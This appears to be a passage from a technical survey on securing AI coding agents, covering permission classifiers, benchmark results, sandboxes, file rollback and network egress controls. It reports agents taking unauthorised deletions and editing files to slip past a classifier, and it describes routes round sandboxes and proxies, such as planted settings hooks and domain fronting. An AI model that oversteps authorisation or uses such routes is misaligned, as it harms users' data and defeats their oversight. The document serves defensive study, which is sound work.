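The disadvantage is that the classifier may lack the fact that matters. Suppose a developer asks the agent to remove unused staging resources, and the agent tries to delete a bucket named `staging-images`. The classifier receives the request and the command, but not an earlier tool result showing that customers are loading photographs from the bucket. It might still block the deletion because the developer never named the bucket, but it would be deciding without the best evidence that the bucket is in use.

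Anthropic has since added a few facts to the classifier's input. For example, before a git command that could discard work runs, the input now includes whether there are unsaved changes. The classifier also checks whether uploaded code is going to a public or private destination.

Codex has a similar reviewer that gets more information. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) reports that this reviewer receives the agent's messages and can open relevant files, such as a test script the agent wants to run. It could therefore read a Makefile before approving `make clean`, which Claude Code's classifier cannot do. However, the Codex reviewer also reads more text that an attacker or the agent could have written.

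### Error rates in March and August 2026

Anthropic's March figures show how the two stages trade one kind of error for the other:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the needless blocks but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17 percent miss rate is imprecise because it comes from 52 dangerous actions, about nine of which got through. Its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 9 to 30 percent.

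Even a classifier that rarely blocks harmless tool calls can block more of them than dangerous ones. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 calls, the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. Auto mode therefore lets the agent continue after a block instead of ending the session.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it sometimes treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it harmed.

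In the August post, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work, which could explain part of the difference.

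Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09 percent even with the checks bypassed, so the models themselves resisted almost every attack and there was little for auto mode to stop. The attacks were also not designed to defeat auto mode. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation.

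### Ambiguous requests: AmPermBench

An independent test of auto mode gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tried it on requests that resemble the clean-up task. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how specific they are, how many things they could refer to, and how much damage a mistake could do. For example, one names a particular job to cancel, while another says only that some old jobs "could use attention". For every prompt, a fixed policy defines which targets the user has authorised and which the agent must leave alone.

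The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model compared each action with the policy, and its verdicts matched a person's on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Of the 253 actions, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those (81.0 percent).

| Route | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
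|---|---|---|
| Through the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The file edits matter because the simulated systems kept their records in the project folder. One file, for instance, listed all the objects in storage. If the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the list instead, and auto mode allows such edits without a check.

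This route would not exist in the same form at the online shop, because editing a local file does not delete a bucket at the cloud provider. But a file edit can lead to a real deletion for teams that describe their servers and databases in project files and use an automated process to make the cloud account match.

The classifier also missed most of the unauthorised actions it did evaluate and blocked nearly a third of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that it reacts to signs of risk, such as a command with many targets, without checking whether the user authorised each target. It could not easily check this because it does not receive the tool results that show who owns what. The agent completed 32.8 percent of the tasks safely with auto mode on and 29.7 percent when the same model ran with the checks bypassed.

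### Why 11, 17 and 81 percent can all be right

Auto mode therefore has three published miss rates that seem to contradict each other. They come from different tests:

| Share missed | What the test contained | Version | Did the classifier see every action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands planted in a study | Published August 2026 | Yes |
| 17% | 52 real overeager actions | Published March 2026 | Yes |
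| 81% | 142 unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests | April 2026 | No, only 91 |

Part of the gap comes from the route. If *s* is the share of unauthorised actions that skip the classifier and *m* is the share it misses among those it sees, auto mode as a whole misses

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*.

In AmPermBench, the classifier never checked 51 of the 142 actions (*s* = 51/142) and missed 64 of the 91 it did check (*m* = 64/91), so auto mode missed 81 percent overall. If the classifier had missed only 17 percent of the actions it checked, auto mode would still have missed 47 percent. Even with a perfect classifier, auto mode would have missed 36 percent, because the classifier didn't check file edits.

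The remaining difference comes mainly from the actions tested. A clearly dangerous command is suspicious in almost any session, but cancelling a job is routine, and in AmPermBench it is wrong only if the job belongs to somebody else or falls outside the request. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and forbidden targets close together. They warn against comparing their result directly with Anthropic's 17 percent.

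Anthropic also changed the classifier between the March and August posts. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave it more context, and its miss rate on those examples fell from 12 to 7 percent. AmPermBench tested the April 2026 version with a single agent model, so the classifier's current miss rate on the benchmark's prompts may be lower.

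AmPermBench is the closest match for the clean-up task because the developer's request is vague, deletion is part of the job, and the likely mistake is an ordinary command with the wrong target. However, none of the three figures is a failure rate for daily work.

### The same operation with and without permission

A classifier can score well on dangerous commands by learning that deletions and payments are suspicious. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, designed a test in which this strategy fails. Each of their 50 scenarios places one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. The evidence permits the operation in two of them but not in the other two, for example because a manager has withdrawn the employee's authority. A guardrail (here, a model that reviews one proposed operation) that always allows or always blocks is therefore wrong half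 the time.

Jing and colleagues tested eight guardrails on 160 of these contexts. Two of them, a general model called Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, made no mistakes. A guardrail trained to detect offensive or dangerous text allowed all 80 permitted operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. That training is of little use for deciding whether someone is authorised to do something, such as whether an employee may issue a refund.

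They also found that a guardrail can block an operation without judging it correctly. In one setup, a smaller model had to explain its decision in a structured format but often got the format wrong, and the system blocked the operation whenever it could not read the answer. No forbidden operations went through, but only 10 of 80 permitted ones did. After a change forced the model to use the correct format, 71 permitted operations went through and still no forbidden ones. The two versions would have scored the same on a test that counted only prevented harm.

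Adding a second reviewer can also cause many wrong refusals. On 1,215 requests from public examples of access policies, Qwen3.5-27B approved 757 of the 767 permitted requests and wrongly approved one other. Requiring gpt-oss-safeguard to agree prevented the wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. Users who face that many wrong refusals may turn the guardrail off.

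The perfect scores may differ from the AmPermBench results because Jing and colleagues gave the guardrails a written policy and the evidence about permission, whereas auto mode's classifier had to infer the limits from a short request. Their test also did not include auto mode, and it covered single decisions rather than long sessions. Still, it suggests that a model can follow authorisation fairly well if somebody writes it down. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages, so if the developer in the two-stage clean-up also typed the names of the four servers to the agent, the classifier could check each deletion against them.

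### Approving effects instead of text

A command can do more than its text suggests, and a written list of targets does not help in that case. Wu and colleagues address this with Caper, which runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves the state of a sandbox with no network access, runs the command there and records what it changes, which sensitive files it reads and where it tries to connect. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. The changes stay if the model approves; otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent a reason.

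Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command. When the reviewing model saw the conversation but no report of effects, it blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0 percent, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6 to 7.8 percent.

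They also compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and 6.9 percent with Caper. Both used the same OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the test compares the two methods fairly but does not measure the classifier that Anthropic ships. None of the tasks included an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to evade it, for example by delaying the damage until after approval.

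Caper would help less with the cloud part of the clean-up. Without network access, the request to delete `staging-images` never reaches the provider, so the report can show that the command tried to connect, but not that the live shop would lose its photographs.

The developer therefore still has a decision to make. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even in auto mode. A single prompt for the four deletions could list each server with its owner, last use and any reservations, which would be much easier to judge than four commands scattered among dozens of others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that agents preview what an action will change and keep a record for later review. In its study, only 20 percent of developers logged or audited what their agents did. A sandbox can reduce the other prompts by letting local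 commands run without approval within fixed limits, so the developer can focus more on the deletions.

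## Choosing a sandbox for the agent's processes

A sandbox limits the damage a bad command can do, which makes it reasonable to let the agent run local commands without asking. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the agent's processes share with the developer's machine. In the lightest sandboxes, the processes share the machine's kernel and most of its files, and the kernel blocks certain operations. In the strongest, the processes run on a different computer.

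A script from the clean-up task helps to compare them. Suppose the agent writes `cleanup.sh` and runs it:

```sh
rm -rf "$STAGING_EXPORTS"/*
cloud server delete staging-test-1
```

The first line is meant to empty the folder that holds the team's staging exports. But nobody has set the variable `STAGING_EXPORTS`, so the shell replaces it with nothing and `rm` receives `/*`, every folder on the machine. Without a sandbox, `rm` deletes everything the developer's account can delete, including the SSH keys and the repository. The second line then deletes a server, as the developer intended.

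*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report of a real agent that made a similar mistake. It tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell reads an unquoted `~` as the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that folder instead.

### Operating-system rules on a process

The lightest option keeps the agent's commands on the developer's machine as ordinary processes and has the kernel restrict them. Linux has three tools for this, which products often combine:

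- Landlock lets a process give up access to files and folders. The process can add restrictions later but cannot remove any.
- Seccomp filters system calls. It can refuse the calls that open network connections, for example, but it cannot protect one particular file, because it cannot read the file names that a process passes to the kernel.
- Bubblewrap starts a program with its own view of the file system, in which some folders are read-only and others are missing. It can also cut the program off from the network.

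On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework does a similar job, using a profile that lists what a process may do. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, reported that Codex used Seatbelt on macOS and, on Linux, Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. Codex has since replaced Landlock with bubblewrap, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. On Windows, Codex uses a sandbox that OpenAI built.

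These rules take effect as the command starts, with no disk image to load or second operating system to boot. Anthropic introduced its version in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and named the lack of container overhead as an advantage. The main weakness is that the agent's processes stay on the developer's machine, so they can still access any file the rules don't cover.

### Why child processes cannot shed the limits

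The harness sees only the command `./cleanup.sh`, which gives no hint of the mistake inside. The sandbox still works, because the kernel attaches its limits to the process and passes them to every process that it starts, as OpenAI explains. For the script, this works as follows:

1. The harness starts a shell inside the sandbox.
2. The shell reads `cleanup.sh` and starts `rm`, which inherits the shell's limits.
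3. `rm` asks the kernel to delete one of the developer's SSH keys.
4. The kernel checks the limits on `rm`, finds that it may not write to that folder, and refuses.

No step depends on the text of the command. If the script had used `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove` instead, the kernel would have received an equivalent request and refused it too, whereas a denylist would have needed a separate rule for each.

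Text matching becomes important again when a harness lets commands leave the sandbox. Claude Code has a setting that lists commands to run outside the sandbox, for tools that cannot work inside it. Anthropic warns that if an entry covers a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and run it with the user's full access. Claude Code can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. If the user has an allow rule that matches the command, the retry runs without a prompt, so a rule that someone wrote to avoid prompts for harmless commands can also let a command run outside the sandbox.

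### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container gives its processes their own file system, built from an image, and the developer chooses which host folders to mount in it. The processes can't read the host's SSH keys unless the folder that holds them is mounted. The host's kernel still handles every system call, so a flaw in that kernel could let a process escape the container.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts another layer between the container and the host. It is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It answers most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. The extra layer slows each system call, so a long calculation loses little speed, but a build that opens thousands of small files may slow down noticeably.

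A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host. Firecracker creates very small virtual machines, called microVMs, that start quickly because they leave out most of the hardware a full virtual machine simulates. A separate cloud machine isolates the agent's processes further by moving the work off the laptop.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares how long several of these options take to return to a saved state. It reports 1 to 10 seconds for restarting a container from a saved image and 120 to 700 milliseconds, not including restoring files, for restoring a Firecracker machine from a snapshot. Neither figure is the time for a first start. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) reports that a full virtual machine often takes tens of seconds to start.

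| Option | What the processes cannot reach | Who enforces it | What they share with the laptop | Time to start or restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | Files and network connections that the rules exclude | The laptop's kernel | The kernel and all files the rules leave open | No separate system to start |
| Container | Files outside the image and the mounted folders | The laptop's kernel | The kernel and the mounted folders | 1–10 s to restart from a saved image |
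| gVisor | The same files, and most of the laptop's kernel | A second kernel, running as a program | Mounted folders and a small part of the kernel | Similar to a container, with slower system calls |
| Firecracker microVM | Everything outside the virtual machine | Virtualisation software and the processor | Hardware and any shared folders | 120–700 ms to restore a snapshot |
| Separate cloud machine | Everything on the laptop | The cloud provider | Only what the developer sends to it | Often tens of seconds |

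The microVM restores faster than the container because its snapshot includes the memory of running programs, whereas the restarted container has to launch them again. A stronger boundary therefore does not have to be slower, and it may cause little of the delay. Dong and colleagues restored a sandbox from E2B, a company that runs agent code in microVMs, in 425 milliseconds on average. The system spent 61 percent of that time waiting for the agent's first response after the virtual machine had resumed.

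### The same script in three sandboxes

In Codex's default sandbox on Linux, the kernel stops `rm` from deleting anything outside the project folder and the temporary folders. `rm` can still delete files inside the project folder, so the developer loses any work that is not yet in version control. The repository's history remains intact because Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only. The second line fails because the sandbox has no network access, so the server is not affected either.

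Next, suppose the developer uses an ordinary container and mounts the repository so that the agent can edit it. `rm` cannot reach the rest of the laptop, but it deletes the project's files, and also the history unless the developer has mounted `.git` as read-only. So a container can protect the project less well than the lighter sandbox, even though it hides more of the laptop. If the container has a network connection and a copy of the cloud token, the second line deletes the server.

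A microVM with its own copy of the repository protects the local files best. `rm` ruins only that copy, and the developer can discard the machine and start another. But the second line works exactly as it did in the container, because the cloud provider receives the same request with the same token.

| | Laptop outside the project | Original repository | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's default sandbox | Survives, except temporary files | Loses uncommitted work | Survives |
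| Container with the repository mounted | Survives | May lose everything | Survives only without a token or network |
| MicroVM with its own copy | Survives | Survives | Survives only without a token or network |

What happens to the local files depends mostly on which folders the agent can write to, and what happens to the server depends on the agent's token and network access. The strength of the sandbox boundary matters most when the agent runs code that may try to break out, such as a malicious package. An overeager agent can do plenty of damage inside the sandbox if there is something valuable in it.

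When the second line fails in Codex's sandbox, Codex may ask to run the script again outside the sandbox, with network access. If the developer agrees, the first line also runs again, now with the developer's full access. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested Codex with routine-looking commands that had hidden destructive effects, and Codex made this kind of request. The approval prompt showed the command and the reason for leaving the sandbox, but not what the command would do to the files. A safer response is to keep the script in the sandbox and allow it to connect only to the provider.

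### What the products do by default

| Product | Is the sandbox on by default? | What enforces it on Linux? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Bubblewrap |
| Codex | Yes | Bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Cursor | Yes | Landlock |
| Gemini CLI | No | A Docker container |
| Copilot in VS Code | No | Bubblewrap |
| OpenCode | It has none | – |

The entries for Claude Code and Codex follow the vendors' documentation, from October and May 2026 respectively. The others come from the comparison in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which used sources from around March 2026.

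When turned on, Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing far more than reading. Commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. But by default they can read nearly the whole computer, including credentials such as the SSH keys and database password on the shop developer's laptop. The developer can prevent this with a setting that blocks reads of the home folder and other places that hold user files, while keeping the project readable.

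Claude Code and Codex both protect certain files inside the folders that commands may change. Claude Code denies writes to its own settings and to the scripts that Git runs automatically. Without this protection, a sandboxed command could give itself more permissions or plant a script that later runs outside the sandbox. Codex makes its own settings folder and the whole `.git` folder read-only.

Codex and Claude Code also respond differently if the sandbox cannot start. According to OpenAI, if bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Codex displays a warning and tries a bundled replacement. Claude Code runs the commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to exit. It also has no sandbox on native Windows. A user can test the sandbox by asking the agent to create a file in the home folder, rather than typing the command themselves. If the file appears and nobody has made that folder writable,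 the sandbox is not working.

A sandbox that is on by default helps only if users keep it on. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 41 involve a sandbox that was too loose or too strict for the work. Some let the agent damage files it could write to. Others blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics processor, and the harness then repeatedly offered to run commands without the sandbox, which encouraged users to turn it off completely. When a command needs one more folder, Anthropic recommends adding that folder to the sandbox, which is safer than exempting the command from it.

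### An 84 percent fall in permission prompts

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use of Claude Code. In a later Anthropic study, testers approved more dangerous commands after many prompts, so a cut of this size could make the remaining prompts more effective.

Anthropic, which sells the product, reported the figure without stating how many people or tasks it covers. It also called the reduction safe without reporting how many harmful actions occurred before and after. Its engineers may have done an unusual amount of work that stays within a project folder, where a sandbox removes the most prompts.

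*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* supports the direction of the result. It tested several agents on 112 small file tasks and counted how often each needed the user. Codex, with its sandbox, averaged 0.4 interactions per task, about 56 percent fewer than the 0.9 for Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, although the products also differ in other ways. Inside the project folder, Codex needed none and Claude Code averaged 0.8. Outside it, the difference was smaller, with 0.8 for Codex and 1.1 for Claude Code.

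The saving therefore depends on how much of the work stays inside the sandbox. The clean-up task would gain less than an ordinary coding task, because most of its important actions go to the cloud provider.

### Sandboxing the shell or the whole harness

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file tools follow permission rules instead, so blocking sandboxed commands from reading the SSH keys does not block the built-in file-reading tool. MCP servers on the laptop and hooks (scripts that Claude Code runs automatically at certain events) have the user's full access. If the shop's agent managed the cloud account through a local MCP server, that server would run outside the sandbox.

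The reverse problem, in which an agent can use the shell to get around a restricted file tool, contributed to 77 of the 290 misuse reports. A user who restricts only the shell or only the file tool may wrongly believe that a file is safe.

The alternative is to run the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or a program such as Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime, which is in beta, applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to the entire Claude Code process, so one set of rules covers its file tools, MCP servers and hooks.

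Pirch and colleagues examined four personal agents, including OpenClaw, and found that all of them control file access and process input at the same privilege level. If an attacker takes over the code that reads untrusted text, the code that protects the files has no separate protection. This is a reason to prefer a boundary outside the agent. Separating these two functions in a finished agent is difficult and error-prone, so some projects run an existing agent inside a secured environment.

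A boundary around the whole harness has to let the harness contact the model provider, read its own credentials and write to its own settings folder. The agent's commands run inside the same boundary, so they may have the same access. OpenAI warns that if a user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

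A command that can write to Claude Code's settings could add a hook that runs without a sandbox the next time the developer starts Claude Code normally. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises users to deny writes to the files that Claude Code loads these settings from. On Linux, the runtime builds its own list of forbidden paths only at launch, so it does not protect repositories that the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic recommends that users review those repositories after an unattended run.

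A team can run the shell sandbox inside a container. The container then limits the harness, and the shell sandbox stops commands from accessing the harness's credential files if the user configures it to. However, bubblewrap may need a weaker mode to work inside a container. That mode exposes information about other processes, and Anthropic advises using it only if the container already provides the necessary isolation.

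The choice depends largely on whether a person is supervising the agent. Anthropic suggests the shell sandbox for everyday work on a developer's own machine but considers it insufficient for fully unattended runs. It says the whole process should always run inside a container, a virtual machine or the runtime if the user turns off permission prompts. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated computers such as virtual machines for code that agents generate, with separate ones for users or jobs that must not share data.

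The shop's developer could run the clean-up in the shell sandbox while present to answer prompts, provided that the sandbox blocks reads outside the repository. To run it every night, the shop should use a separate machine with a fresh copy of the repository and only the narrow token for the task. A company that wants to require isolation has fewer options. Administrators can enforce Claude Code's shell sandbox through settings they control, but Claude Code does not check whether it is running inside a container. The company would need other software to prevent developers from running it outside one.

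An enforced sandbox can still fail. Sandboxes have had flaws and misconfigurations, and Rashidi reports that capable models can find and exploit known kinds of weakness in containers. Teams should therefore install security updates promptly and keep valuable credentials out of even a strong sandbox.

### Undoing changes to local files

No sandbox boundary protects the files that the agent has to change, but a system can keep the old versions until somebody has checked the new ones. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that state whether the user could recover the files, 40 percent describe a partial or total permanent loss. Agents lost uncommitted code and personal files that had no backup.

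The reports cover 13 agent harnesses. Of the 207 reports that describe actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 44 percent concern overwritten or corrupted files, 39 percent deletions and 17 percent leaked secrets. Version control helps with only some of these losses, because Git does not track files outside the repository or files the user has configured it to ignore. Git also stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent may be able to delete.

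The researchers behind the study built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files. It works in this way:

1. Each of the agent's commands runs with YoloFS as its entire file system, so it cannot reach the real files directly.
2. When a command changes a file, YoloFS changes a copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but keeps the original.
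3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot make this decision.

Reading a secret is irreversible, so YoloFS can pause a program that tries to open a protected file, show the user the file's path and wait for an answer. The answer can become a rule for that path that applies to every program. By default, YoloFS prompts the user before a command touches the home folder, so it would have stopped the faulty `rm` there. It would also have kept the repository's original files.

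The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected the damage and restored the files in eight. In one of these, a tool for checking code style had deleted two files, and the agent identified the deletions as unusual and undid them.

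In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. YoloFS still held the deletion for the user to review, but the researchers did not test whether a user would catch it. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a large project, a harmful deletion could be one of hundreds of changes and much harder to notice.

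Staging had little effect on speed. Reading and writing a large file took about as long as on a standard Linux file system. In a test that repeatedly changed and rebuilt the Linux kernel, the only notable slowdown was an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to apply changes to more than 100,000 files. On the 112 routine tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99 percent of the time and needed user intervention 0.4 times per task, the same as Codex with its sandbox.

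### Restoring running programs

Restoring only files can leave a running program with memory that no longer matches them. For example, if the agent's Python session has loaded a settings file and the system then restores an older version, the session still holds the newer settings in memory and may act on them. DeltaBox avoids this by restoring files and memory together.

In tests by Dong and colleagues, one agent step changed on average only about 12 percent of the process memory and 0.005 percent of the stored files. DeltaBox therefore saves only what has changed. For files, it freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top, so it can return to an earlier state by switching layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the process and starts a new process from that copy when needed.

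DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a state, a delay that goes unnoticed because the agent is waiting for the model's next response. Restoring a state takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the frozen copy is no longer in memory and DeltaBox has to rebuild the process from disk. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, saving and restoring took up 1 to 2 percent of total running time in DeltaBox and 39 to 51 percent in the other systems.

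DeltaBox is designed mainly for agents that try many solutions and backtrack, and for training, where many copies start from the same state. Unlike YoloFS, it does not show a user what each command changed. A team that wants protection from mistakes would still need a way to decide when to return to an earlier state.

### When a rollback keeps the damage

Yan's sandbox makes that decision automatically. It blocks commands on a denylist, runs harmless ones directly and copies the project folder before any other command. If *Sₜ* is the state of the files before a command *C*, and Δ is the change that *C* makes, the state afterwards is

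*Sₜ₊₁* = *Sₜ* + Δ if *C* succeeds, and *Sₜ₊₁* = *Sₜ* if *C* fails.

In Yan's tests, the sandbox restored the files after all 20 induced failures. Copying a 250-megabyte project raised the time to install a package from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 39 percent, although Yan reports it as 14.5 percent.

The rule helps with a half-finished installation but not with a harmful command that succeeds. The shell reports the exit code of the last line of `cleanup.sh`, which is the request to delete the server. The sandbox restores the project only if that request fails. If the provider deletes the server, the script counts as a success, and the sandbox discards its copy of the files that `rm` deleted. The denylist would not help, because it checks the command `./cleanup.sh` and not the lines inside the script. YoloFS avoids this problem by keeping the old files until the user decides, whatever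 the exit code.

Other designs postpone the decision until the end of a task. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each coding agent a separate copy of its workspace, where it can work without permission prompts, and later merges the results. *Cordon* (2026) holds requests to other systems along with the staged files, then either applies or cancels all of them.

Such a system could hold the request to delete `staging-test-1` until the developer had seen that the same script also emptied the repository. But if the agent's next step depends on the provider's reply to a request, the system has to send that request before the developer has reviewed anything.

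## Controlling network access, secrets and actions on outside systems

An agent can delete a remote database without escaping its sandbox. Suppose the online shop runs the clean-up in a fresh microVM that contains the developer's cloud token, which the agent needs to delete the test servers. If the agent instead asks the cloud provider to delete the order database, the request goes out over an ordinary network connection, and the provider accepts the token and deletes the database. The microVM has still protected the laptop, as it was designed to do.

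### Do sandboxes settle what an agent may do?

Companies that sell authorisation software conclude from such cases that sandboxes address the wrong problem, or only half of it. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, by the chief executive of the vendor Permit.io, distinguishes host isolation, which limits how far a malicious process can move on a machine, from authority isolation, which limits what a process can do through legitimate services. An agent whose token can merge code or deploy to production doesn't need to escape its container to cause damage, and the article predicts that most damaging incidents will look like authorised misuse. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research on software identities, goes further. Its analysis of a post by another vendor, PlainID, calls sandboxing "the wrong control boundary" for agents and recommends a policy check before every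 tool call and database query.

Isolation also determines which tokens the agent has. A program outside the sandbox, called a credential broker, can hold the token and attach it to the agent's requests, so that the agent cannot copy it or leave it in a log. *aiAuthZ* ranks three ways to stop an agent from bypassing a policy check. The weakest is a scan that reports an error if the agent still has its own shell or web tools beside the checked ones. A private network whose only exit is the checkpoint is stronger, and a credential broker is the strongest. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, shows why a team might want a broker. An audit of its agents had found 12 API keys in a shell startup file and a settings file that every user of the machine could read.

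Policy checks and isolation depend on each other. A policy check on tool calls does not cover a request that the agent's shell sends directly to the provider with a token from an old file, as happened at PocketOS, so the vendors' products depend on isolation to keep such tokens away from the agent. Even with isolation, a broker has to decide which requests should get the token. If it attached the token to every request, the agent in the microVM could delete the order database without holding the token itself.

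### Closing the network and opening a few hosts

A broker controls the agent's requests only if they have no other way out. Egress control, which limits the outside addresses a process may contact, closes the other routes. In Claude Code's shell sandbox, as Anthropic describes it, a connection goes through these steps:

1. The operating system removes the direct route. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network environment with no connection to the real network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to Claude Code's proxy.
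2. The proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others, runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code gives its address to each command.
3. A command such as `curl` asks the proxy to connect it to `api.cloud.example`.
4. The proxy compares this name with its lists of permitted and forbidden hosts. The permitted list starts empty, and in manual mode Claude Code asks the user about each new host.
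5. The proxy looks up the host's numeric address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the one from which a cloud machine can collect its own credentials.
6. If the host passes, the proxy opens the connection and relays the encrypted traffic.

The first step makes the others dependable, because a program that ignores the proxy fails to connect. Most database drivers ignore the proxy, so an agent that found the order database's password could not log in with an ordinary database client from inside this sandbox.

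Whether a command can reach an unlisted host depends on Claude Code's mode. In auto mode, the agent names the hosts that a command needs, and the approval classifier reviews them together with the command. Its approval covers only that command. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, commands can reach unlisted hosts unless the user or an administrator has turned on a strict list, so a team should turn it on for unattended runs. Like the rest of the shell sandbox, the proxy does not cover Claude Code's web-fetching tool or MCP servers on the laptop.

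Teams that run many agents often use Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends blocking all network connections to and from these agents by default, then allowing only DNS lookups, a gateway that checks tool calls, and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model provider. The rules need to identify outside hosts by name because their IP addresses change.

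*Caging the Agents* gives each type of agent its own list of allowed network destinations. Research and development agents can contact Anthropic, GitHub and the project tracker Linear, while operations agents can contact Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. These lists need regular updates because addresses change and developers sometimes need temporary access to a new destination. If a list is too short, the agent can't finish some tasks.

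Limits on network access are not yet standard. Pirch and colleagues found that only some of the personal agents they examined filter network traffic. There is also little research on the subject, and only one of the 39 papers Rashidi reviewed deals mainly with egress control.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

An agent can leak a secret only if it can read the secret and contact a destination to send it to. Anthropic therefore argues that a sandbox needs to limit both what the agent can read and where it can connect. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send the developer's SSH keys to an attacker.

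Without file limits, the agent could get around the network limits by changing a shell startup file or Claude Code's settings to run planted instructions outside the sandbox later. Users can turn off Claude Code's file isolation but keep the network limits, though Anthropic advises this only for work that users trust not to widen its own access. A downloaded project cannot change this setting.

File limits remain important even when the list of allowed hosts is very short, because the list is never empty. The agent's harness has to contact the model provider, and most coding tasks also need a code host or a package registry.

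### How data can leave through a permitted host

Filtering by host name doesn't control what the agent does on a permitted host. Suppose the shop permits `github.com` so that the agent can work on its repository. If a planted instruction told the agent to post the database password in a stranger's public repository, the proxy would relay the connection because the host is permitted. Docker, whose sandboxes use a similar proxy, and Anthropic both warn that agents could leak data through broad domains such as this one. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in SplitBench, its system for testing coding agents.

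A program can also use domain fronting to get past a proxy that checks only the site named when an encrypted connection opens. On some hosting networks that serve many sites, the program can name a permitted site at that point and then request a different one inside the connection.

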